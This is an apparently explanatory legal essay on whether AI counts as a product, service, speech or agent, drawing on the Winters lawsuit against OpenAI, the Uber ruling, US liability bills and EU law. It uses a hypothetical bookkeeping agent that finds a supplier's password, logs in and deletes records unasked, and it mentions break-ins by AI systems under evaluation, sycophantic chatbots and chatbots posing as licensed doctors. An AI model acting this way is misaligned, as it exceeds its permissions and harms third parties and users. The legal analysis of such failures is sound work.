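# AI as product, service, speech or agent: how legal classification shapes which risks regulators see

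## What a legal classification decides

Legal classification means deciding which legal category a thing falls under, and therefore which rules apply to it. Courts and legislators now have to classify artificial intelligence, mostly using categories older than the technology. They can treat an AI system as a product, like a car or a drug; as a service, like the work of a clinic; as speech, like a book; or as an agent that acts on someone's behalf. The classification differs between countries, and often between branches of law within one country.

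A lawsuit from July 2026 shows how much legal classification matters. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, over medical advice. This account follows Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, so it consists of allegations.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, at first to ask about geography, politics and the Bible. That October he asked about numbness in his thigh, and ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025, when he asked about a prostate test, it offered him a treatment plan. Its reminders to see a doctor became rarer as the conversations grew longer. ChatGPT went on to diagnose dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It advised him to stay in his recliner and to consider his dizzy spells serious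 only after he had had eight to ten more. On 13 July 2025, hours after ChatGPT had described a tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous", he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. His doctors thought immobility had probably caused it.

In a similar case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for tapering the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

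### One injury under several labels

Three terms of liability law recur in all such cases. Negligence, or fault liability, makes a defendant pay for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, and the claimant has to prove that failure. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. In a product case, the claimant has to prove only that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings and that the defect caused the injury. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong committed by someone acting for them, such as an employer whose driver runs someone over while making deliveries.

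Winters's lawyers pleaded eight claims, and a court would have to answer quite different questions to decide them. Two are strict liability claims that treat ChatGPT as a product. For these, the court asks whether the design was defective when it left OpenAI's control and whether users got adequate warning. The label on the screen read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." How hard OpenAI tried to make the design safe does not matter to the design claim. The warning claim comes closer to fault, even though it is also a strict liability claim, because in California a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers that it knew of or could have known of at the time.

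The negligence claims are about the company's conduct rather than the product. The court asks what a reasonable firm would have done, and Winters argues that it would have tested for longer and built hard stops into conversations about medical care. The evidence is therefore largely deadlines and internal warnings. Winters alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled the safety team and cut months of testing.

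Another claim treats the conversations as the practice of medicine. California forbids practising medicine without a certificate, and a newer provision forbids developers and deployers of AI systems to use terms implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. If OpenAI broke either rule, and the breach caused the kind of injury the rule exists to prevent, California's evidence code presumes that the company failed to take due care. The burden of proof on that question, which Winters would carry in an ordinary negligence claim, would then shift to OpenAI. The newer provision took effect in January 2026, about six months after Winters's embolism, which seems to weaken that part of the claim.

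None of the eight claims treats ChatGPT as a legal agent, meaning a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind them. If one did, the court would ask whether OpenAI is liable for ChatGPT as an employer is for an employee. Winters also has no reason to raise the category of speech, because that is a defendant's argument. In an earlier case, according to an article in the National Law Review, Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI, argued that users have a constitutional right to receive what its chatbot generates. The dispute then becomes whether the law may penalise the words at all.

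OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals, as CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). In court filings, it has called ChatGPT a "software based service". Another article in the National Law Review predicts that this description will decide the case if the court accepts it. That seems right for the strict liability claims but too strong for the others, since a firm that provides a service also owes its customers reasonable care. OpenAI has some precedent for its position, since courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), but it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. The San Francisco court has joined the Winters suit to others under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability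 Cases", as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *AI in Health Care* (2026), but that title does not determine whether ChatGPT is legally a product.

### Five things a category fixes

The differences between these claims come down to five questions, and every legal category supplies its own answers to them.

1. Who owes the duty? A product claim runs against those who made or sold the thing, and a licensing rule binds whoever practises. California's provision on implied licences names both the developer, who builds the model or system, and the deployer, who puts it to use, often for customers. Winters also sued Altman personally, on the theory that he took charge of the safety work before release and so took on the company's duty himself.

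2. What event triggers it? For strict liability it is the supply of a defective product. Most EU product rules start to apply when a company places a product on the market, that is, first supplies it commercially. Negligence needs a careless act and an injury that follows from it. A licensing rule may need no injury. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed medical professionals, one of them with an invented licence number.

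3. Which harms count? Bodily injury counts almost everywhere. Many liability rules exclude pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. Winters lost his career and his home, and he can include those losses because they followed from a physical injury. A user who lost as much through bad investment advice might have no product claim at all. His privacy claim concerns a harm that the others leave out, interference with his freedom to think and decide for himself. Discrimination is another harm that depends on the category: Patricia Williams, a law professor interviewed by Northeastern University, points out that civil rights and fairness laws can govern services in a way that does not fit a product that broke.

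4. What must the claimant prove? Under every label Winters has to show that the advice contributed to his embolism. The rest varies. For a design defect it helps to show that a safer design was available, and his lawyers argue that OpenAI already had one, since ChatGPT could end a conversation automatically and did so for copyright requests. For negligence he needs the company's internal record.

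5. What information reaches an authority? A lawsuit brings documents to the parties, after an injury, if somebody sues. A regulator whose category covers the system can ask sooner. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into seven companies and the effects of their companion chatbots on children and teenagers. An advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration is considering whether generative AI tools for mental health are medical devices. If they are, their makers may have to put evidence before the agency in advance of a sale. A tool outside the device category does not go through that review, however many people use it for the same purpose.

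### Models, systems and four kinds of failure

The word "AI" covers several things that a court might be classifying. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. GPT-4o, the model in the Winters case, takes in text and produces text. A system is a model plus what a company builds around it: the interface, standing instructions, filters and any stored memory of earlier conversations. ChatGPT is a chatbot, which is a system that converses, and its advice does harm only when somebody reads it and acts on it.

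An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps, for example by browsing, buying or running code. The name does not by itself make the software an agent in the legal sense. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, mention agents that book appointments, negotiate contracts and manage portfolios. Such software can cause harm without any human decision between its output and the damage. Ning and Ding argue that product liability law presumes that manufacturers control their products, and that systems that adapt after sale weaken this presumption.

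It matters whether the law applies to the model or to the system in use. ArentFox Schiff describes a randomised study of chatbots in medical scenarios by the Oxford Internet Institute, with more than 1,200 participants. The chatbots correctly diagnosed 94% of cases when researchers gave them the full clinical details directly. People who relied on the same kind of tool chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with a simple web search, largely because they left out symptoms and the chatbots did not draw them out. The first figure measures diagnosis and the second measures choice of action, but an inspector who tested only the model would probably have missed the problem. Winters complains about both the model and the system. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, comes mostly from how a company trains its model, while stored memory is a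 feature of the system.

These things can fail in four ways.

Content harm is harm from what an AI system says or shows, such as defamation or encouragement of self-harm. The embolism is an example, if Winters's account is accurate.

A malfunction is a system's failure to do what its maker built it to do. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and the message offering crisis help did not appear in ten of them.

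Misuse occurs when a user wants something harmful and the system does it. Women have brought a proposed class action against Elon Musk's AI company over fake sexual images of them made by its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Autonomous misbehaviour is a harmful action by an AI system that neither its developer nor its user asked for or intended. The main example is the 2026 series of break-ins by AI systems under evaluation.

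A single case can involve several kinds of risk. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a suit by a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and professional contacts. His alleged conduct is misuse, but she also claims that GPT-4o's design reinforced his delusions, which would be a content harm, and that OpenAI did nothing after she named him and asked it to step in. A judge who sees only a user's wrongdoing will look no further than the former boyfriend, while one who treats ChatGPT as a defective product, or as a service that OpenAI ran carelessly, will also examine the company's role.

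### The Uber ruling

Judges faced this sort of choice well before generative AI. In October 2014 Elite Taxi, an association of taxi drivers in Barcelona, sued Uber's Spanish company for unfair competition. Uber's smartphone app connected passengers with non-professional drivers. Local law required a licence for each taxi, and neither Uber nor the drivers had one. The Spanish court concluded that it could not decide whether Uber needed authorisation until it knew what kind of service Uber supplied. It referred that legal question to the EU's highest court.

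The classification mattered because the EU's e-commerce directive protects an "information society service", meaning a paid service delivered electronically, at a distance and on individual request. A Member State may restrict such a service from another Member State (Uber operated from the Netherlands) only on grounds such as public health, security or consumer protection. The restriction must be proportionate, and the state must first notify the European Commission and the service's home country. A separate directive on services in general allows licensing schemes only if they do not discriminate, serve an overriding public interest, and achieve something that a milder measure could not.

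In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Uber's app was part of an overall service whose main component was transport. The Court accepted that putting drivers in touch with passengers is in principle an information society service, but found that Uber did more. Without the app, these drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have taken them. Uber also set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver, and had some control over the quality of the vehicles and the conduct of the drivers, whom it could exclude.

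Both directives then ceased to apply. The EU had adopted no common rules for urban transport of this kind, so its regulation was left to the Member States, within the general rules of the Treaty. National and local authorities could now ask Uber, as they ask taxi firms, who is driving, in what vehicle, and with whose permission. Those questions concern passenger safety and fairness to licensed competitors, and they hardly arise for a company that only passes on booking information. The new classification also removed a source of information for the Commission, because the e-commerce directive's duty to notify it before restricting a service does not apply to a state that regulates Uber as transport.

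The claim to examine is that AI's legal category decides which failures courts and regulators see, as well as who pays for them. If that is right, rules written for defective products, careless providers or harmful statements will make content harm easier to see than autonomous misbehaviour. But a legal label may follow attention as easily as direct it, since Barcelona's taxi drivers had noticed the problem three years before the Court named it. Research into metaphors for AI also bears on this objection.

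## AI as a product in injury claims

Winters's strict liability claims require proof of a defect, and American law recognises three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plan. Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the classic example of a Coca-Cola bottle with a hairline fracture that explodes in a customer's face. A design defect lies in the plan itself, so every unit shares it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they would not notice. A chatbot could have a manufacturing defect if a server ran a corrupted copy of the model. Such cases are probably rare, and most complaints about AI concern design or warnings.

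Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, traces how the tests for these defects came to differ. In 1965 the second Restatement of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of American law, set a strict standard under which a product is defective if an ordinary consumer would consider it unreasonably dangerous. That test worked for exploding bottles but less well for designs, since almost any car would be safer if it were slower. Most courts now weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. The third Restatement, of 1998, is more demanding and requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable harm and kept the product's benefits. Few courts have adopted that rule in full, but a safer alternative is strong evidence under the looser test too. Under either test the court weighs risks against benefits, much as it would in a negligence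 case, although the claim is still called strict liability.

### The design test with numbers

Suppose a chatbot company could add a feature that detects when a user is in a mental health crisis, stops the conversation and offers a helpline. In this example, with invented figures, the feature costs $2 million a year and prevents two injuries a year, each worth $5 million in damages. Spending $2 million would save $10 million, so a design without the feature looks unreasonable. The feature would break even if it prevented only one injury every two and a half years.

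The company will reply that the feature also interrupts people who are in no danger. If it wrongly stops 100,000 conversations a year, and each interruption costs the user $20 in lost time and annoyance, the total cost doubles to $4 million, still well below $10 million. There would have to be 400,000 false alarms a year for the total cost to reach $10 million.

A claimant who wins this argument has proved a defect but must still prove that it caused the injury. If five users a year are harmed without the feature, and it would have saved two of them, any given claimant has a 40% chance of being one of those two. A civil court normally requires more than 50%. Chat logs can raise the probability in a particular case. If they show that the user told the chatbot plainly what they were about to do, the claim is much stronger than average.

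Suppose a software firm sells an AI agent for bookkeeping, and a shop asks it to reconcile a supplier's invoices. The agent finds the supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's system and deletes the records that do not match. Nobody asked for this or intended it. The obvious alternative design would require a person to approve every action outside the shop's own files. We can assume this would also cost $2 million a year across all customers.

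| Input | Crisis detection | The agent's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | Two preventable injuries a year | Unknown: perhaps once in ten years, perhaps once in a thousand |
| Loss each time | $5 million | Unknown: perhaps $5 million, perhaps $500 million |
| Share the alternative prevents | All of those two | Unmeasured: assume 80% |
| Yearly cost of the alternative | $2 million, plus false alarms | $2 million, plus whatever customers lose when the agent has to wait |
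| Expected yearly saving | $10 million | Between $4,000 and $40 million |

The guesses range from low enough to make the approval step a waste of money to high enough to make omitting it indefensible. A jury could not choose between them on this evidence, which helps the developer because the claimant carries the burden of proof.

Foreseeability is a further difficulty because it depends on how broadly one describes the risk. Anyone who builds agents can by now foresee that they will sometimes exceed their permissions, but not that this agent would empty a supplier's database. The claimant will argue for the broad description and the developer for the narrow one, and the Restatement's test does not specify how detailed the description should be.

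The comparison makes the chatbot case look somewhat better than it is, since prevented injuries are hard to count there too. But a company with millions of stored conversations can estimate how often its detector works. For agents, the best figures would come from developers' own tests, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

### Product or service

This arithmetic matters only if the thing is a product. According to Sharkey, courts separated services from products when strict liability arrived because they did not want doctors, architects or accountants, who sell judgement, to pay for bad outcomes without proof of carelessness. A product came to mean a physical article, and one California court described a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". Software fitted the definition of a product badly and that of a service only a little better. It has no physical form, and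 programmers often wrote it to order for a single client, as an architect designs one house. The third Restatement later likened mass-marketed software to goods and custom software to a service.

Sharkey wants courts to ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply to software, not whether software is tangible. The main reason is mass production. ChatGPT runs on the same code for everybody, so a single flaw can injure a huge number of people, and the maker can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers. Courts have reasoned this way before. A federal court in Hawaii refused to treat scuba lessons as a product partly because the firm marketed them to a small group, while an appeals court treated navigation charts as products because they reached every buyer unchanged.

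Sharkey also argues that lawsuits produce information. The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug based on clinical trials, but new side effects appear once a larger and more varied population takes it. The threat of a lawsuit gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for them, and its findings go back to the regulator. Sharkey thinks product liability could do the same for AI while legislators work out what rules to write. She also rejects the objection that AI changes too much after sale for product liability to apply. The US Supreme Court has held that a manufacturer of bare-metal turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, the maker of an image generator may have to act once it learns that users are retraining it to produce abuse images. If the definitions still give no answer, she would have courts place liability on whoever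 could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost.

Courts disagree about whether product liability applies to software. A California state court dismissed product claims against social media companies because users do not experience a platform uniformly, and product liability assumes that "a product is a static thing". A federal court in the same state assessed the platforms feature by feature and allowed claims over endless feeds and the lack of time limits to proceed. The federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death, also allowed product claims over a chatbot to proceed.

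The consultant Petruta Pirvan develops the objection about uniformity in an article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Pirvan argues that AI is closer to a service, where liability depends on professional care, because AI systems behave differently depending on the data they receive, the setting, and the skill of the people who install and run them. Pirvan favours a hybrid of product and service liability. The argument seems right about many failures, but it does not rule out defects in the AI itself, just as a car can have defective brakes even though its safety also depends on its driver.

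Sharkey concedes that an agent a developer has fine-tuned on one law firm's documents looks more like a service, because it is no longer mass-marketed. This may be a more serious problem for the product label, since businesses will often connect agents to their own accounts, files and permissions, and those connections let an agent do harm. The label is therefore weakest for some of the systems most capable of autonomous misbehaviour, although the underlying model could still count as a mass-produced component. The drug analogy is also limited, because patients notice side effects and can sue over them, whereas nobody has a claim if an agent breaks into a system and damages nothing.

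### The AI LEAD Act

In 2025 two US senators, the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed to settle by statute whether AI is a product. Under their bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (S.2937), a "covered product" is any artificial intelligence system. The bill defines such systems very broadly, to include software that can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions by almost any computational method, so a delivery firm's route planner would qualify along with ChatGPT.

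A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the product. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates it, even for personal purposes, so on a literal reading Winters was a deployer when he asked about his thigh. That would rarely matter, because deployers are liable for harm mainly when they substantially modify the system or deliberately misuse it. They are also liable in place of a developer who is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

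The list of harms is much broader than in ordinary product law. Besides physical injury and property damage, it includes financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The supplier with the deleted records could claim for its lost business, and a user could claim for savings lost through bad investment advice.

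The bill would let claimants sue over careless design, careless warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when people use or misuse the product in foreseeable ways. Only the last is strict liability. Oddly, the bill applies the alternative-design test to careless-design claims and provides no test for strict liability claims, so judges would have to find their own.

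A claimant does not have to show that a safer design existed if the product's design is "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not define that phrase, but the third Restatement uses it for products like exploding cigars, which are so dangerous and so useless that there is no point in asking about a safer version. A companion chatbot that urged children to hurt themselves might qualify, but a bookkeeping agent that occasionally made mistakes would not, because it is plainly useful.

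The drafters defined "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", as well as the choice of training data and the testing. A developer could therefore hardly argue that behaviour it never planned is not part of the design. A court may also infer a defect, without proof of a specific flaw, from the kind of incident that ordinarily results from a defect. This would help the supplier, but the supplier would still have to meet the "foreseeable" requirement in the alternative-design test. That test also applies to the product "at the time of sale or distribution", and neither has taken place if an agent causes damage while its developer is still testing it.

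Under the bill, the Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue in federal court. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the law would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier, and states could keep stronger protections. The Senate read the bill twice and sent it to committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

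### A bill about human control

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures to adopt. The bill covers less than the federal bill but is more specific about autonomy. It applies to general-purpose AI models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption of infrastructure if they ran without meaningful human control. It designates these models as products under existing state law and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model "acted autonomously" or contrary to its design.

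The main innovation is a list of factors for judging defects. A court would have to consider whether a person had a genuine capacity to understand, direct and countermand the model in time to prevent the harm. What that requires depends on the model's autonomy:

- approval of each action, where a person works with the model interactively;
- live monitoring and the ability to step in, where a person supervises it;
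- limits fixed in advance, with monitoring and a means of stopping it, where it runs on its own.

A stop button that nobody could realistically press in time does not protect the developer from liability. The court would also consider whether the developer had tested these controls under realistic conditions, not only in a laboratory.

Under the bill, the supplier's lawyers in the bookkeeping example could ask whether anyone at the shop could have seen the login coming and stopped it. A single case can provide that evidence, so they would not need to show how often agents delete strangers' records. The cost-benefit comparison would still apply, because the bill adds its factors to state law rather than replacing the existing tests, but a missing control would itself count as a reason to find a defect. The bill also requires developers to keep logs, test results and incident reports for six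 years. If the records are missing, the court may assume that they would have hurt the developer's case.

The Future of Life Institute's leaflet *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) is less exact than the Institute's bill. In the leaflet, liability falls only on the few companies that train or control the largest models. Under the bill, distributors and deployers who contributed to the harm can also be liable, jointly with the developer. The leaflet also gives a training threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, but meeting that threshold is only one of two ways to count as a frontier developer under the bill.

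### The European directive

The European Union has gone further than either proposal by adopting rules that apply from 9 December 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product however the customer gets it, whether on a device, through the cloud or by subscription. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, and information as such is not a product.

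A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. This test resembles the older American consumer test, and it does not require the claimant to make the calculation above. A claimant can argue that the public expects bookkeeping agents not to break into other companies' databases without knowing how often they do. Under the recitals, which guide interpretation, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product acceptable, so a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would give the manufacturer little protection.

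The limits lie in the damage. Only natural persons can claim, and only for these losses:

- death or injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Oddly, a freelancer who uses one laptop for work and family can claim for damage to the laptop but, according to the recitals, not for damage to files used for both purposes.

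The supplier in the example therefore has no claim. It is a company, its records are professional data, and what it lost is money. American design law might recognise that loss, but a defect would be hard to prove. A defect is easy to prove under the European directive, which excludes this kind of loss. The directive would apply if the same agent had wiped somebody's family photographs, or disabled a hospital system so that a patient came to harm. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French outlet ActuIA, reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client, and that the directive makes a company selling an agent under its own brand liable for injuries to people but not for lost money.

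For harms it covers, the directive makes proof easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company does not comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut each of these presumptions. The courts would have to decide whether the 40% chance in the chatbot example counts as "likely".

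Manufacturers can still escape liability if they prove that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that matters a great deal for autonomous misbehaviour. This is in tension with the recital on unexpected behaviour. But the relevant time can run for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes any period when it can still send updates, so an AI developer would have to keep up with new research on how its systems fail. Another defence covers a company that proves it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the company will probably not be liable for most harm caused by systems it is still testing.

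### National laws and the missing half

An injured person cannot rely on a directive against a company until it has become national law. Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished this step by August 2026. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the firm could find no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The survey also notes that the new rules apply to products marketed after 8 December, a correction from 9 December in the original text. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament on 4 December. For now, an Austrian claimant may have to rely on a 1988 statute, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

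Chatbots already on the market stay under the old rules unless an update or continuous learning changes them so substantially that they count as new products. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will clarify when a software error justifies damages.

The national versions differ in ways that matter for AI. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft omits it. A developer whose agent did something that no researcher had anticipated could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from information it holds, while Finland's would limit such orders to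 existing evidence. This difference could decide a case in which the record of an agent's actions is spread across thousands of log entries.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion to the directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Pirvan explains that it would have let courts presume a causal link and given claimants better access to evidence. Its absence matters most when someone misuses a sound system, for example when a clinic runs a diagnostic tool on patients it was not built for. The victim then has to prove carelessness under one of 27 national laws. Businesses, and people with privacy or discrimination complaints, are in the same position. The proposal would have made their claims easier to prove, but it would not have obliged any country to compensate a type of loss that its law excluded.

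Harm during testing has revived the argument over liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) puts it to the Italian MEP Brando Benifei that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible before commercial deployment. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover the testing and development of AI. The Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

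### What the five questions return

| Question | US Senate bill | Future of Life Institute bill | European Parliament and Council directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Developer; sometimes deployer | Frontier developer, with distributors and deployers | Manufacturer, then importer and others in the supply chain |
| What triggers it? | Harm from a product already sold or distributed, for design claims | Harm from a defective model, under state law | Damage from a product on the market or in service |
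| Which harms count? | Physical, financial, reputational, emotional | Whatever state product law compensates | Injury, private property, private data |
| What must the claimant prove? | Usually a safer alternative design | A defect, with missing human control as a factor | A defect, with presumptions to help |
| What reaches an authority? | Documents, if an attorney general sues | Nothing automatically; six years of records | Nothing automatically; published appeal judgments |

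The last row is the emptiest because none of the three texts requires a developer to report an incident to anyone. The records that the Institute's text calls for stay inside the company until somebody sues. The Commission will collect European judgments in a public database, but they will arrive years after the events. An attorney general could obtain a developer's files through a lawsuit but would first have to hear about the problem from another source. If the supplier restores its lost records from a backup the same afternoon, it has little reason to sue, and the developer may be the only one who knows why the records vanished.

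## AI as a product in European safety regulation

Product safety law can be enforced before anyone is injured, whereas product liability law depends on an injured person suing. In the EU, manufacturers of toys, lifts or medical devices must show that their products are safe before selling them, and authorities can act against products they find dangerous.

The manufacturer first states the product's intended purpose, which determines the safety requirements that apply. A wristband that measures heart rate is a medical device if its maker sells it for detecting heart disease, but not if the maker sells it to joggers. In a conformity assessment, the manufacturer checks the product against the applicable requirements, and an independent body must also check riskier products. Official European standards make this easier because the law presumes that a product built to a standard meets the requirements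 the standard covers. The manufacturer then attaches the CE marking and places the product on the market. It must keep monitoring the product for problems, and national market surveillance authorities can inspect the product or order a recall.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies this process to software that learns. Prifti's *Is Artificial Intelligence a product or a service?*, written before the Act was adopted, likened its design to the EU's rules for medical devices. The Act bans some practices, requires openness about others (for example, companies must tell people that they are talking to a chatbot) and leaves most AI systems alone. The full process applies only to "high-risk" systems. Their developers must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and ensure adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also monitor the system after it is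 sold, and a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment.

### Classifying one agent

The bookkeeping agent that logged in to a supplier's system and deleted the records in it shows how the high-risk test works. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out most of the test's steps.

1. The software has to be an AI system. The definition covers a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The agent qualifies. The Act has no separate category for agents, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

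2. A system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety check. The agent is neither. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has also narrowed the idea of a safety component. The developer must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and automation or convenience alone does not count.

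3. A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and migration. Reconciling invoices is not on the list. Nannini and colleagues class a recruitment agent that ranks candidates as high-risk, but a finance agent only if it assesses people's creditworthiness.

4. Some systems on the list escape through an exception, which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) also discusses. It covers systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. Software that only converts job applications into a common format would probably qualify.

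A company cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a person make the final decision. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. Angene (2026) adds in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision that a human makes.

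A bookkeeping agent sold only for bookkeeping is not high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, the same software counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly useful, for example as an assistant for any kind of office work, unless the developer consistently limits its use or excludes the high-risk uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the assistant sorting CVs. If the developer clearly excludes recruitment and a shop turns the agent into a recruitment tool anyway, the shop can take on the developer's duties.

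The agent's ability to find a password and use it on a stranger's database does not affect any of these steps. The general office assistant would need logs, human oversight and robustness tests because somebody could use it to reject job applicants. Those measures might well prevent the deletion, but the bookkeeping version can do the same damage without having to meet any of these requirements. Nannini and colleagues advise developers of agents to start by listing everything the agent can do outside its own software, and whom that affects. The list would reveal the danger, but the high-risk test does not take such a list into account.

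### A draft and a delay

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and has until August 2027 to finish them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The high-risk rules themselves do not yet apply either. They were due in August 2026 for the Annex III list and August 2027 for regulated products. The amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, according to a research briefing, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Systems that were on the market before a cut-off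 date stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. (There is a separate regime for systems intended for public authorities.)

### Models without a purpose

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act classified AI systems by what they were for. GPT-4o, the model in the Winters case, can draft a sermon, write code or discuss a prostate test, and its developer did not have to choose among these uses. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this kind of model familiar to the public while the proposal was still under negotiation. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models that classifies them by capability rather than by use.

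A general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its developer must document it and give information to companies that build on it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. They must test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate a model as having it. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

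The EU AI Act treats a model and the system built on it separately. If a small firm builds a bookkeeping agent for a shop on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is responsible for the model and the firm for the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents worsen the gaps in knowledge between the companies involved. Here, OpenAI may know from its tests how often the model exceeds its permissions, and the firm knows which permissions the agent has, but the shop that has to supervise the agent may know neither.

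Supervision is split in a similar way between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office oversees the models. Under the amending law, it also has sole authority over most systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities generally supervise agents from unrelated firms, but several countries had not appointed theirs when the Future of Privacy Forum checked in 2026.

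### Models that nobody outside can use

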